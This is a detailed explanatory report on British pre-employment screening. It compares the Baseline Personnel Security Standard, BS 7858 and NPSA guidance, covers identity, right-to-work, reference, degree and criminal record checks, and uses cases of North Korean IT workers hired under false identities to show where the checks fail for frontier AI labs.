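# Screening staff without security clearance in Britain: the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, Trusted Research guidance and frontier AI labs

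## What British employers check without government vetting

Pre-employment screening checks a person's identity, record and honesty before an employer gives them access to its premises, information or systems. The British government investigates people only when their post needs a security clearance. Employers and universities screen everyone else. A common model is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a set of four checks on people who work in or for government. The checks cover identity, the right to work in the UK, recent employment, and unspent convictions (those whose legal rehabilitation period has not ended).

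Much of the official advice on screening comes from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a part of the security service MI5 that was called CPNI until 2023. NPSA is the government's technical authority on physical and personnel security. It also publishes Trusted Research, with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is guidance on protecting research from theft, misuse and foreign interference. Both kinds of advice matter to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs recruit from many countries and, as private companies, mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to check new hires.

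These measures all guard against insiders. NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023), a good practice guide for employers, defines an insider as a permanent, temporary or contract worker who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes. Locks and firewalls do little to stop someone who already has access. BSI, the British standards body, repeats a government warning that an insider could assist or carry out almost any physical or electronic attack, and that only an insider could carry out some of them. In May 2023, a month after the guide came out, NPSA widened its definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, which makes every employee an insider. The narrower definition is still more useful for screening, which tries to identify the few people who would misuse their access.

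### The Baseline Personnel Security Standard

Version 7.0 of the BPSS, dated June 2024, gives the standard three purposes: to ensure that people are entitled to take up the job, to protect the government's estate and assets, and to provide a basis for vetting where a post needs a clearance (UK Government, 2024). The standard applies to civil servants, members of the armed forces, temporary staff, contractors and suppliers. The employer runs the checks after a candidate accepts a provisional offer, and makes a formal offer only once the candidate has passed. It may not use the checks earlier to reduce the number of applicants.

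The employer checks the candidate's identity using documents or a digital service. The right-to-work check confirms that immigration law allows the candidate to do the job. For the employment check, the employer compares the candidate's account of at least the past three years with tax records or references. The criminal record check shows any unspent convictions, which the employer considers case by case.

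The BPSS does not include a credit check, a social media check or an interview about the candidate's loyalties, although an organisation may add checks that are lawful and proportionate. If a check is incomplete because the candidate has lived in the UK too briefly for the usual records to exist, the organisation can employ them and manage the risk, or turn them down. The Cabinet Office's *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2014), the official web page for the BPSS, tells organisations that take the risk to record the details for audit.

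A person who passes the Baseline Personnel Security Standard check can access only the OFFICIAL material their role requires. OFFICIAL is the lowest of the government's three classification tiers. They can access SECRET material only as an exception, under supervision and with written authorisation from the organisation's security team. Even then, the UK Government rules out any role in which they could put together a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, policy or project. They cannot access TOP SECRET material or anything another country has classified CONFIDENTIAL or above.

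A BPSS pass has no expiry date, but an organisation reviews it when the person moves to another employer, comes back after more than a year away, has only limited permission to stay in the UK, or reports a change in circumstances such as a conviction. Because the BPSS is a pre-employment check, nobody can withdraw it later, so the security team has to deal with concerns about someone already in post by other means.

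### How national security vetting differs

National security vetting is a government investigation of a person that ends in a security clearance. The UK Government's *National security vetting* says the BPSS is "not a formal security clearance", but the main clearances all build on it. A Counter Terrorist Check, for posts close to people, places or material of interest to terrorists, adds a security questionnaire, a search for spent as well as unspent convictions, and a search of MI5's records. Security Check clearance, for people with long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET assets, adds a check of their credit and financial history. Developed Vetting, for frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET assets, adds a full review of the person's finances, a detailed interview with a trained investigating officer, and interviews with referees. Clearances are also reviewed, within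 ten years for a Security Check and seven for Developed Vetting.

The BPSS and vetting therefore use different evidence. Under the BPSS, an employer checks a candidate's claims against documents, tax records and a criminal record certificate. Vetting officers can also consult intelligence records and, at the top level, question people who know the candidate. Someone recruited by a hostile intelligence service who has a genuine passport, a real job history and no convictions would probably pass the BPSS, but vetting officers would also check the name with people who might recognise it.

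Before an employer can have someone vetted for a sensitive post, the department responsible for the post must decide that it needs a clearance and at which level. A sponsor then sets up the application with UKSV, the government's vetting agency, and the candidate fills in the forms. The Cabinet Office's *Obtaining personal information held by UKSV* (2020) describes the people on the agency's files as applicants for positions or contracts where a sponsor had identified a requirement. Individuals cannot apply for themselves, according to *How to get security cleared*, a guide from the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs. A university or company that does no government work therefore has no ordinary route to clearances for its staff, however valuable the things they handle.

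HM Government's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) describes personnel security controls of every kind, including vetting, as sensible precautions that "cannot provide guarantees". Pre-employment screening is one of seven areas in NPSA's self-assessment tool, according to City Security Magazine's *Strengthen your organisation's personnel security with the NPSA maturity assessment tool*. The others include monitoring, investigation and security culture.

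### What a private employer can use instead

A private lab or university must apply the BPSS only to people whose work on a government contract gives them access to government assets. It still has to check the right to work, as every employer does, and some regulated occupations have their own rules. Beyond that, it may copy the BPSS, adopt British Standard 7858, follow NPSA's guide, or combine them. Other voluntary schemes include the "national hiring standard", which the screening firm Reed promotes and which draws on the BPSS and BS 7858.

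BS 7858 began in the private security industry. Guarding companies must follow it to get approved status from the Security Industry Authority, the industry's regulator, and some insurers make it a condition of cover. The 2019 edition widened the standard to any "secure environment". BSI's examples include employees with access to IT infrastructure, laboratories that work with sensitive substances or technology, and the cleaners of government buildings. Employers have to buy the text, whereas the BPSS and NPSA's guide are free.

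NPSA wrote its guide for operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and water, and encourages other businesses to use it as they see fit. It is advice on how to design a screening policy, so it gives no number on several points where the two standards do.

| | BPSS (version 7.0, June 2024) | BS 7858:2019 | NPSA guide (April 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Government bodies and their suppliers; others by choice | Approved security contractors; other private employers by choice | Critical infrastructure operators; others by choice |
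| Years covered | At least three | Five, or ten where the role calls for it; three before a conditional start | At least three; at least five for full screening |
| Longest unverified gap | Under six months, continuous or cumulative | 31 days | No fixed limit; the employer sets one |
| Financial checks | None in the baseline | Search of public records for court judgments and bankruptcy | At the high level only |
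| When screening must be complete | Before the formal offer, with an exception for people who have passed before | Within 12 weeks of a conditional start (five-year screening) or 16 weeks (ten-year) | Before the start date, or as soon as possible after it |

Full screening under BS 7858 covers at least five years of a person's history, and an employer must confirm three years of it before letting them start conditionally. These figures come from the bulletin *Publication of BS 7858:2019* (2019), in which the National Security Inspectorate (NSI), an auditor of security firms, quotes the standard's main clauses. NPSA's guide mistakenly gives the minimum screening period as three years.

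The two standards differ most on gaps in a candidate's history. A candidate who spent five months out of work, and says so, can pass the BPSS without documenting the time. Two separate gaps of three months would call for evidence, because the six months can be cumulative, but the BPSS only recommends this. BS 7858 requires written confirmation for any gap longer than 31 days. With top management's prior approval, a candidate who cannot document a period may instead swear a statutory declaration before a solicitor or similar officer, which can cover one gap of up to six months in the latest five years.

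Under BS 7858, the employer also searches public records through a credit reference agency and compares the candidate's name with sanctions lists, watchlists and fraud databases. A candidate with a bankruptcy or county court judgments of more than £10,000 can still be hired if a senior manager signs to accept the risk after the candidate has had a chance to explain. Earlier editions also included a character reference, but the 2019 edition dropped it because, according to BSI, the practice was too easy to abuse.

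BS 7858 is stricter than the BPSS overall but more lenient on timing. An employer that uses it can let a new recruit start work once three years of history are confirmed and finish the rest over the following three or four months, with up to four more weeks if it can show that it has been chasing replies. Government bodies can let someone start before all the checks are done only if that person has passed the BPSS before and has had fresh identity and right-to-work checks. They should complete the remaining checks within three months. A conditional start carries little risk in a post where harm would build up slowly, such as through fraud in small amounts, but it is a poor choice where a person could copy something irreplaceable in their first week. BS 7858 does not oblige employers to use the conditional period, so a cautious employer can apply its five-year and 31-day requirements and also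 follow NPSA's advice to finish screening before the person starts.

Both standards appear to be current. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's page for the BPSS still gave 28 June 2024 as the date of its last update. Team Matrix's *BS7858 screening*, a vendor's guide for employers, named the September 2019 edition of BS 7858 as the current one in August 2026. One standards shop lists BSI's *Screening of individuals working in a secure environment* (2019) with a publication date of December 2022, but it is selling the 2019 edition. In June 2026, BSI's *GW/3*, the work list of a committee on private security, gave a total of twelve projects in progress but showed only ten. None of the ten concerned BS 7858, but a revision may be among the other two.

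NPSA's 2023 guide is partly out of date. It describes version 6.0 of the BPSS, from 2018, and uses the older definition of an insider. In March 2026 WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, drew attention to newer NPSA guidance in *(TLP:CLEAR) UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026). The newer guidance sets out five principles for thinking about insider risk in general. Employers who follow the 2023 guide should use it for the structure of their screening and take the details of each check from current sources.

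### Matching the checks to the post

The most useful part of that structure is its three levels of screening. At the minimum level, the employer verifies the applicant's identity, confirms their residency and right to work, and has them sign a declaration about their criminal record. The medium level adds a basic criminal record certificate, the most recent academic qualifications, relevant professional qualifications, a search of the media and internet, and a reference from the latest employer, which should cover at least three years of employment and preferably five. At the high level, the employer also asks past employers to confirm dates, posts and reasons for leaving, seeks references from line managers where it can, and makes financial enquiries.

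NPSA's minimum level falls well short of the BPSS because it relies on a signed declaration, which NPSA notes depends on the signer's honesty, and does not require the employer to confirm any past jobs. The medium level is the first to roughly match the BPSS, and it adds qualification checks and media searches. A company's claim that its staff are "screened to NPSA standards" is therefore hard to assess unless it names the level.

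To decide which level a post needs, NPSA recommends a role-based risk assessment. This is an exercise in which an organisation looks at its whole workforce by role and asks what each role could damage. NPSA's *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) ties the risk to the access that a role has to the organisation's assets. A job title or salary band can be a bad guide to that. NPSA's *Role Based Security Risk Assessment* lays out the work in six steps, for a group drawn from across the organisation:

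1. Identify the organisation's critical assets.
2. Identify the threat to them, in terms of a hostile actor's intent and capability.
3. Assess how likely that threat is to occur.
4. Assess the impact on the business if it does.
5. Review whether existing countermeasures are adequate.
6. Propose new measures, in proportion, where they are not.

NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* applies the method to an invented manufacturer with about 500 staff, which makes its goods in Britain and sells them worldwide. The security manager lists the company's assets, sorts them into categories and identifies the threats before considering the roles.

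NPSA offers no formula for turning the assessment into a screening level, so the last step is a judgement. In a company like that one, a packer who handles finished goods might need only the minimum. A buyer who sees supplier prices and customer lists could need the medium level. A finance manager who can release payments, or an engineer who administers the design files, could need the high level. A cleaner who has keys to the design office at night may carry more risk than the job title suggests. Existing safeguards also matter, and the finance post carries less risk if every payment needs two signatures.

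Employers grade posts in this way mostly for speed and fairness, since identical checks for everyone add delay and employers should not collect information that is irrelevant to the job. But the grades work only if each person's access stays within the limits assumed when the post was graded. If the packer can walk into the design office, or an old login still opens the customer database, someone with minimum checks can reach an asset that called for high ones. Under BS 7858, employers should keep unscreened people away from sensitive information, assets and equipment. Promotions and transfers can create the same problem more slowly, and NPSA suggests further screening when someone moves to a post with more responsibility.

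### Who does the checking, and for whom

In most organisations the human resources department runs the checks. The security department deals with any concerns they raise and helps decide the level of screening for each post, and lawyers review the forms and procedures. NPSA advises making one senior person responsible for the whole process. HR teams also generally administer the BPSS, while security teams should assess adverse criminal record results and cases in which satisfactory checks proved impossible.

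Employers can outsource this screening, within limits that vary. Government bodies may outsource the entire BPSS, including the decision to pass someone, but NPSA says the final recruitment decision rests with the employer. Under BS 7858, the employer keeps ultimate responsibility and should review each completed file itself. The SIA warns approved contractors that they cannot outsource some elements of the standard, and tells them to obtain a file that accounts for every stage, not just a certificate of completion.

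Hiring a specialist screening company can help because it may have staff who speak the necessary languages, contacts abroad and a sense of which countries' records are reliable. But these companies compete on speed, and one under pressure to close cases has a motive to accept a weak reference. NPSA therefore suggests that employers speak to existing clients, ask how the company handles inconsistent results and screens its own staff, and reserve the right to audit its work.

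A screening policy most easily misses contractors, because another firm recruits them. NPSA's rule is that they should undergo the same screening as permanent employees with the same access, since the harm a person can do depends on what they can reach, whoever employs them. If the rule were looser for contractors, anyone who expected to fail the checks for a permanent job could come in through an agency.

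An organisation can screen its contractors itself, require the contracting company to do it, or appoint a third party. If it relies on the contracting company, NPSA recommends a right to audit, financial penalties for inadequate screening, and terms that bind every subcontractor to the same duties. The two firms should also agree in advance which findings would rule someone out, and the contracting company should refer borderline cases to the organisation whose assets are at stake. On the first day, someone has to confirm that the person who arrives is the one the contracting company screened, for instance by comparing photographs exchanged between the firms. If contractors cannot be screened to the same standard as employees, NPSA suggests escorting them on site or confining them to certain zones, with passes that distinguish them from employees.

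## Confirming identity and the right to work

NPSA advises employers not to begin any other part of the screening until they are satisfied that they know who the applicant is. Every later check depends on the name, so a good reference or a clean criminal record certificate is useless if it belongs to somebody else.

NPSA separates identity into three elements. Biometric identity is a person's physical features, including the face, fingerprints, voice and DNA. Attributed identity is given at birth and consists of the person's name, place of birth and parents' names. Biographical identity is the history a person builds up later through addresses, qualifications, jobs and marriages. Anyone can learn another person's name and birthplace, but a long history is much harder to invent, and it is hard to pass off another person's face as your own, at least in person. No single method tests all three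 elements well, so NPSA recommends using documents and databases together for at least some posts.

### Inspecting documents

Under the BPSS, the employer must see evidence of the candidate's full name, date of birth and address, together with photographic identification, and keep a copy. *Annex A* (2024), the government's list of acceptable documents, divides them into two groups. The first consists of originals such as a passport, a UK driving licence, a birth certificate or a recent council tax statement. The second is proof of current address, which can be a bank statement, mortgage statement or utility bill from the past six months, but not a mobile phone bill. The employer can accept documents in the second group in digital form. *Annex A* also lists National Insurance numbers, but warns that people can acquire them fraudulently and that an employer cannot rely on one alone.

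These documents differ a good deal in strength. NPSA's ideal document comes from a reliable issuer who demanded evidence of identity first, is current and hard to forge, and carries the owner's name, photograph and signature. A passport meets that description. A birth certificate has no photograph and may have few security features, so it supports an attributed identity but doesn't connect it to a face. NPSA also calls it a "breeder document", one that people use to obtain others. Someone who uses a false birth certificate to get a passport will have a genuine passport that passes any inspection.

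An employer that has the original document can examine it under ultraviolet light and with a magnifying glass, and compare the photograph with the applicant. This exposes basic forgeries, but NPSA accepts that often only experts can identify sophisticated forgeries. An employer that recruits internationally will also see passports its staff have never handled. The Home Office's *Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2025) directs employers to published archives of identity documents for comparison.

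Employers can instead use a digital identity provider, whose software checks an image of the document and tests whether the person presenting it is the rightful holder. Like an inspection in person, this covers attributed and biometric identity, and it suits employers whose staff have little experience of checking documents. Under the BPSS, government bodies should use an approved provider and must still assure themselves of the results.

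Whichever method it uses, the employer must compare the result with the person who turns up for work. The UK Government requires employers who inspect physical documents to do so on or before the first day. After a digital check, the employer must confirm that the photograph and personal details in the result match the person who has arrived. This step links the checked identity to the person who will receive the laptop and passwords, but it is easy to skip because HR already has a successful check on file and the manager has probably met the recruit by video.

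### Applicants with few papers or a short history in Britain

Some honest applicants have no photographic document. The BPSS allows the employer to make a risk-based decision on whatever evidence the applicant has, which can include a signed photograph and a statement from a countersignatory. The countersignatory is someone in a recognised profession, or of good standing in the community, who has known the applicant for at least two years, or three under NPSA's guide. The statement gives the applicant's name and address and how long the two have known each other. The employer should contact the countersignatory to confirm that they wrote it.

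A countersignatory who knows the applicant personally can confirm that the face matches the name, which a database cannot do. However, the check depends on the countersignatory being reliable, and an applicant who has just moved to Britain may not know anyone here who qualifies. An impostor could also supply a telephone number that an accomplice answers, so it is safer for an employer to find the countersignatory's workplace independently and call its switchboard.

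To check an applicant's biographical identity, the employer, or a company acting for it, searches databases such as the electoral register and credit reference files for the applicant's name, date of birth and addresses. A long and varied record suggests that the identity is genuine, because a fraudster would need years to create such a record. The search shows only that the identity exists, so the employer also has to check that it belongs to the applicant by asking them about details in the record that a stranger would be unlikely to know.

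Searches of electoral and credit records often find little about recent arrivals, who may be unable to vote and may have no British bank account, credit card or mortgage. NPSA treats this as a possible sign of a false identity, but a thin record is normal for a researcher who arrived last month. By contrast, someone using the stolen identity of a settled British resident will have a full and convincing record. The databases can also contain duplicates, errors and people who have died or moved abroad. An employer that treats an empty file as a failure will mostly turn away honest foreigners. For a newcomer, a passport and an official immigration record are much better evidence than a credit file.

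### The right-to-work check

The right-to-work check often uses the same passport, but it has a different legal purpose. An employer that carries it out correctly before someone starts work gets a "statutory excuse", a defence against a civil penalty if that person turns out not to have permission to do the work. Employers can obtain this excuse in three ways.

| Route | Who can use it | What the employer does | How long the excuse lasts |
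|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check | People with documents on the Home Office's lists | Examines the originals and compares them with the person | The whole employment, or until a time-limited permission needs a fresh check |
| Digital provider | Holders of British or Irish passports, or Irish passport cards | Obtains the provider's result and compares it with the person | The whole employment |
| Home Office online service | Mainly people with an eVisa, an online immigration record | Enters a share code and date of birth, then compares the photograph with the person | The whole employment, or until a time-limited permission needs a fresh check |

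For a manual check, the employer must hold the original documents, but the applicant can post them and then appear by live video. A scan or an image held up to a camera is not enough. The employer checks that photographs and dates of birth agree, looks for expiry dates and limits on the type of work, and makes a dated copy. It keeps the evidence from any of the three routes while the person works there and for two years afterwards.

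Most foreign recruits now use the online service, because the Home Office has replaced physical residence permits with eVisas. The recruit generates a nine-character share code, which begins with W and lasts 90 days. The employer enters the code on the employer's side of the website and sees the recruit's photograph, permission and any restrictions. Checking a screenshot or the recruit's own account gives the employer no protection. This route is harder to defeat with a forgery than the other two, because the record comes directly from Home Office systems. Its weak point is the step where the employer compares the photograph with the person, which can be done by video call.

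If an applicant cannot produce documents or a share code, perhaps because an application is still pending, the employer can ask the Home Office's Employer Checking Service, which aims to reply within five working days. A positive answer gives the employer a statutory excuse against a civil penalty for six months. A countersigned photograph cannot replace that answer, so an applicant can satisfy the employer about their identity and still be unable to start work.

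When a worker's permission is time-limited, the employer must check again before the statutory excuse expires. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest reforms, describes a 28-day extension for some existing workers who applied to renew their permission in time. The extension does not apply to new recruits, who cannot start until the employer has completed a first check.

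The excuse fails if the employer knows that the person is not allowed to do the work, or if it is "reasonably apparent" that a document is false or belongs to someone else. The Home Office's test is whether an untrained person would notice the problem on careful examination without technological aids. An employer deceived by a good forgery can therefore avoid a penalty but still have an impostor on its staff. An employer with something valuable to protect has reason to examine documents more closely than the law requires.

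NPSA's 2023 guide gives an outdated maximum civil penalty of £20,000 for each illegal worker. The Home Office raised it in February 2024, through its *Code of practice on preventing illegal working* (2024), to £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for repeat breaches. The £60,000 maximum still applies under the code that took effect in October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Preventing illegal working and right to work checks* (2026). Knowingly employing an illegal worker is a crime. NPSA's guide gives the maximum sentence as two years, but the Immigration Act 2016 had already raised it to five.

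### Digital identity and the October 2026 reforms

In September 2025 the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital ID scheme that was intended to curb illegal working and would have replaced much of this system. Andy Burnham dropped it when he succeeded Starmer in July 2026. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reported a projected cost of £1.8 billion over three years and a petition against the plan with nearly three million signatures. Burnham's team said right-to-work checks would stay mandatory for all employers, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

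The government has continued to regulate private identity providers instead. The first statutory rules for providers of right-to-work checks, the *Supplementary code for digital right to work checks* (2025), took effect in December 2025. In March 2026 the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes published a pre-release of the next version, the *Supplementary code for digital right to work checks* (2026). It still covers only people with British or Irish passports or passport cards, so a lab that buys a digital identity service will need another way to check most of its foreign recruits.

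A revised Home Office code came into force on 1 October 2026, as Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026) confirmed the next day. UK Visas and Immigration updated its own *Right to work checklist* (2014) for employers on the same date. The three routes remain. Morgan Lewis, working from the draft code in August, identified two main changes to how employers use digital services:

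- An employer that chooses a digital provider must use one on the official register, with a note confirming that it can carry out right-to-work checks. Until then, registration was only a recommendation.
- An employer that wants to use facial recognition to match a recruit to a document or online record must do so through a registered provider and keep the comparison. It must also offer another way to prove identity if the software finds no match.

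Facial recognition remains optional, so employers can still compare faces themselves. The change matters most to companies that hire remotely, because they can now have a registered provider match a recruit to a Home Office record as well as a British passport. The employer remains liable if the check is faulty.

The reforms also extend the civil penalty regime beyond direct employees to some individual subcontractors, workers supplied through chains of companies, and people who find work through online matching platforms. Under the 2025 guide, employers did not need a statutory excuse for self-employed workers, although they were strongly encouraged to make sure that someone ran the checks. According to DLA Piper's *Be Aware UK* (2026), however, a business that buys services for its own internal operations will not generally be liable. A lab that pays an outside firm to maintain its servers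 may therefore have no legal duty to check the engineers, even if they can reach its most valuable files. It would have to require those checks by contract.

### What a valid right to work leaves out

A right-to-work check does not cover whether the person is honest, owes money, has relatives under pressure from a foreign government or takes instructions from one. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service can hold a valid visa or be British.

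The timing of repeat checks has little to do with security either. An employer has to check a British citizen only once, but may have to check a foreign colleague several times. Repeat checks establish only whether the foreign colleague still has permission to work, so they don't serve as a security review of either employee. Employers must apply the check to applicants of all nationalities alike. Some foreign researchers in sensitive subjects also need a separate government approval, ATAS.

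Government departments do not treat the right-to-work check as a test of allegiance. The Civil Service has its own nationality rules, which reserve some posts and apply on top of the ordinary check. These rules do not cover contractors or private companies.

### North Korean IT workers

North Korea has posed the most serious recent test of identity checks by placing IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for the state. In March 2024 a United Nations panel of experts reported an estimate that this brings in $250 million to $600 million a year. In September 2024 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, part of the Treasury, judged it "almost certain" that these workers were targeting British firms. It warned that a firm that pays one may be breaching sanctions, so an employer can face legal trouble even if the worker does the job well and steals nothing.

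Google's Threat Intelligence Group documented the spread of North Korean IT workers into Europe in *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (2025). It described one worker who ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States in late 2024 and sought jobs with European defence and government organisations. The worker invented references and used some personas to vouch for others. Google also found North Korean workers on projects in the United Kingdom ranging from ordinary web development to blockchain and AI applications. In another case, a company laptop supposedly in use in New York was running in London, with helpers in both countries.

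Okta, an identity software company, reported in September 2025 that it had linked more than 130 false identities to over 6,500 job interviews at about 5,000 companies. Most of the companies were American, but more than a quarter were elsewhere, including in Britain. Okta also saw a marked rise in interviews at AI companies. Its figures cover interviews rather than hires, so they show how often employers encounter false applicants but give little indication of how often they hire them.

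The clearest account of a failure comes from KnowBe4, an American security training company. In July 2024 it disclosed that it had hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check, which found no problems because the engineer had used a real American's identity. The photograph on file was an altered stock image. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert when the engineer's new laptop began loading malware, and staff isolated the machine about 25 minutes after the first suspicious activity. The company said it lost no data.

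Amazon caught another worker by timing keystrokes. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that keystrokes from the Arizona laptop of a systems administrator, hired through a contractor, took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon, far longer than they should have from inside the United States. Someone abroad was controlling the machine. The scheme often relies on helpers who keep such laptops in their homes. An American court sentenced one of these helpers, Christina Chapman, to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025 for a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 companies.

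Of NPSA's three elements, KnowBe4 had two, a genuine name and a genuine history, and a database search would have supported both. It lacked a reliable link between that identity and the face on the screen. Both KnowBe4 and Amazon found the problem from a computer's behaviour, after the person had started work and already had access.

British right-to-work rules would stop only some of these hires. A freelancer who claims to live and work abroad needs no British immigration permission, so the client may never run the check. Employers can check staff who say they are in Britain entirely by post and video call. Morgan Lewis recommends controls that would make substitution harder, such as keeping a photograph for later comparison, checking identity again at induction and whenever a worker changes assignment, and linking the right-to-work record to the workplace pass. If a contract lets a worker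 send a substitute, the firm advises employers to approve and check that person before they start work.

For remote posts with sensitive access, the simplest additional measure is to have the recruit collect the laptop in person and show the original passport. The person handing it over can compare the recruit with the passport, the right-to-work record and an image kept from the interviews. The recruit has to travel, and an accomplice could still collect the laptop and pass it on, so the employer also needs to watch for unapproved remote-control software and for logins from places where the employee is not supposed to be.

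## Checking employment history, criminal records and time abroad

After confirming a candidate's identity, an employer can check the three years of work or study that the BPSS covers and look for unspent convictions. Extra rules apply to anyone who spent six months or more of those three years abroad. The checks are cheap and mostly routine for someone who has always lived in Britain, but much harder for a researcher who arrived recently, because British records contain almost nothing about them.

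### Confirming past jobs

An employer can confirm a British job using tax records from PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages. The UK Government lets organisations accept a PDF of these records from the candidate, which avoids waiting for a former employer to reply. Since the candidate could alter the file, a careful employer might ask to see the online tax account during a video call. PAYE records don't cover jobs abroad or show how someone behaved at work.

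NPSA advises employers to confirm a candidate's dates of employment, positions, duties, salary and reason for leaving, but former employers often give only the dates and job title. They gain nothing from being frank about someone who has left, and they worry that commenting on the person's character could lead to a lawsuit. Many also allow only the HR department to reply, which rules out the manager who knew the person best. NPSA says references should not conceal facts relevant to the new role, but someone who resigned under suspicion may still get the same brief reference as a valued colleague.

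Reference requests often produce little information. *Slipping Through the Net*, a guide for local councils from the fraud prevention organisation Cifas, reports that the screening firm Reed requested 101,969 references over one year and received 62,092, or 61%. Of those, 81% contained only dates, so fewer than one request in eight produced anything more. The figures are several years old and cover all sectors, so the rate for research posts may differ.

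Reed also found that 31% of the references it received disagreed with the candidate's account. Many of these discrepancies are probably innocent, since candidates often misremember dates. Cifas advises employers to ask the candidate for an explanation first and, if the candidate stands by their account, to go back to the referee.

If a former employer refuses to give a reference, the new employer can use payslips, bank statements or tax documents to confirm the period of employment. For self-employed candidates, the BPSS requires evidence of the dates and the status of the business, which HMRC, an accountant, a bank or clients can provide. Contractors often work through an umbrella company, which employs them and handles their pay. Cifas recommends getting the reference from the umbrella company, although it may know little about the contractor's work.

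A reference from a fake referee is a more serious problem than a brief reference. NPSA advises employers to confirm that the company exists, contact it to check that it sent the reference, and not rely wholly on telephone numbers from the candidate. Cifas prefers employers to send requests to a head office address instead of a named individual. These steps would make it harder for a fraudster to vouch for himself under another name, as some North Korean IT workers have done. NPSA also tells employers not to contact a candidate's current employer without permission, so they may not be able to confirm the most recent job until after the others.

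Short contracts need references too. Cifas describes a worker who got a week-long contract with reduced checks and no reference. The worker had committed fraud at the previous employer, and stole electronic devices worth £5,000 on the last day of the new contract.

Some databases record misconduct that a reference leaves out. Participating government bodies search the Internal Fraud Hub, which lists civil servants who were dismissed for fraud or would have been if they had not resigned. These people cannot work for a participating body for five years. Private employers can join Cifas and search its fraud databases. The London Borough of Lambeth also joined and, in nine months, found 17 flagged candidates among people it had already accepted for agency posts. Two of the first five it investigated further had served long prison sentences for fraud.

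### Gaps between jobs

Employers differ on how long a gap must be before they ask for evidence. The threshold is six months under the BPSS, although organisations can set a stricter one, and 31 days under BS 7858. Cifas recommends that candidates fully explain any gap of three months, and NPSA suggests that checking shorter gaps may be neither necessary nor proportionate. Loughborough University's *BPSS Guidance*, which applies only to staff and doctoral researchers on contracts that require the BPSS, tells departments to account for and verify any gap.

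The evidence depends on what the candidate was doing. Someone who was claiming benefits can provide a letter from the Job Centre. Someone who was travelling can show passport stamps. NPSA notes that these may be missing for European countries, in which case the employer can ask for other documents. A professional who knew the candidate at the time can also write a personal reference. This evidence doesn't prove what the candidate did every day, but it makes a prison sentence or a job that ended badly harder to hide.

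### Confirming degrees

An AI researcher may have spent much of the past three years at a university. The employer should ask the university to confirm the dates of attendance, the course and the result, and compare its answer with the original certificate and the application form. NPSA warns that a reply can take several weeks, and university holidays abroad can add to the delay.

A certificate alone is weak evidence of a qualification. Cifas reports that fake certificates can cost as little as £50, and "degree mills" sell bogus qualifications that require little or no study. Some mills cite bogus accreditation agencies, so the employer should also check who accredited the institution. Cifas considers academic qualifications more open to fraud than professional ones, because professions such as accountancy keep a register that employers can search. AI research has no such register, so the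 employer has to rely on the university.

Two national services help with this:

- **Higher Education Degree Datacheck (HEDD)** charges employers a fee to verify where someone studied in the UK, when they attended and what degree they received. It also lists known bogus institutions.
- **UK ENIC**, the national agency for recognising foreign qualifications, helps employers understand how a foreign degree compares with a British one.

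UK ENIC compares a foreign university's degree with British qualifications. This comparison does not prove that the candidate earned the degree, so the employer should still contact the university.

### The basic criminal record check

In England and Wales, the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) issues basic criminal record checks, which show unspent convictions and unspent conditional cautions. Disclosure Scotland and AccessNI issue the equivalent in Scotland and Northern Ireland. According to DBS's *Where to apply for your criminal record check* (2022), an employer requesting a basic check should use the agency for the place where the job is based. The choice of agency can affect the result, because a conviction may be spent under one nation's law but unspent under another's.

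How long a conviction stays unspent depends on the sentence, not the offence. Once a conviction is spent, most employers must treat the person as if the offence had never happened, and cannot reject them for failing to mention it. The periods listed in NPSA's 2023 guide are out of date for England and Wales, where shorter ones took effect in October 2023.

The fee for a basic DBS check fell from £21.50 to £20 on 5 October 2026 (DBS, 2026). Candidates who apply for themselves wait three days on average. Employers can also apply through a registered intermediary, which may add its own charge. The government's page for employers, *Get a basic DBS check for an employee or volunteer*, allows up to 14 days for a check requested this way. If the result is clear, a candidate who applied directly can have DBS email the employer a link, then give the employer a one-time code to open it. This is safer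 than accepting a paper certificate, because the employer sees the result on DBS's own website.

A basic certificate does not show convictions after its issue date, and it may list one that has since become spent. It also leaves out convictions that were already spent when it was issued, and arrests or investigations that led to no further action. Basic certificates have no official expiry date. The BPSS lets organisations decide whether to accept one that is more than 90 days old, and requires them to check that it matches the candidate's identity documents.

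Any employer can ask for a basic check for any job, but the law limits fuller checks to certain roles. These include doctors, barristers, people who work with children, and some posts that affect national security. NPSA gives air traffic controllers and certain employees of the Crown as examples of the last group. A standard check costs £20, the same as a basic check, and also shows spent convictions. An enhanced check costs £41 and may include information from local police files.

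NPSA's list includes accountants but not researchers at private AI companies, however sensitive their work. A lab may therefore be able to run a fuller check on its accountant than on an engineer who can copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The lab cannot get around this by making the engineer request and hand over their own police record, and NPSA warns that employers who do this face a fine.

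### Records from other countries

A basic check reveals very little about someone who has just arrived in Britain, because UK agencies cannot search criminal records held abroad. Foreign offences occasionally appear on a certificate, according to DBS's *Working with children in the charity sector and overseas aid organisations*, but employers cannot rely on this. DBS strongly recommends getting criminal records from the countries where the person has lived.

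The law requires some overseas criminal records checks in health and education, but elsewhere they are just best practice, according to the government's *Guidance on the application process for criminal records checks overseas*. A lab also can't assume that the Home Office has already seen a foreign police certificate, because Skilled Worker visa applicants must supply one only for listed occupations in health, education and social care. The list includes nurses, schoolteachers and childminders, but not university lecturers, research scientists or programmers.

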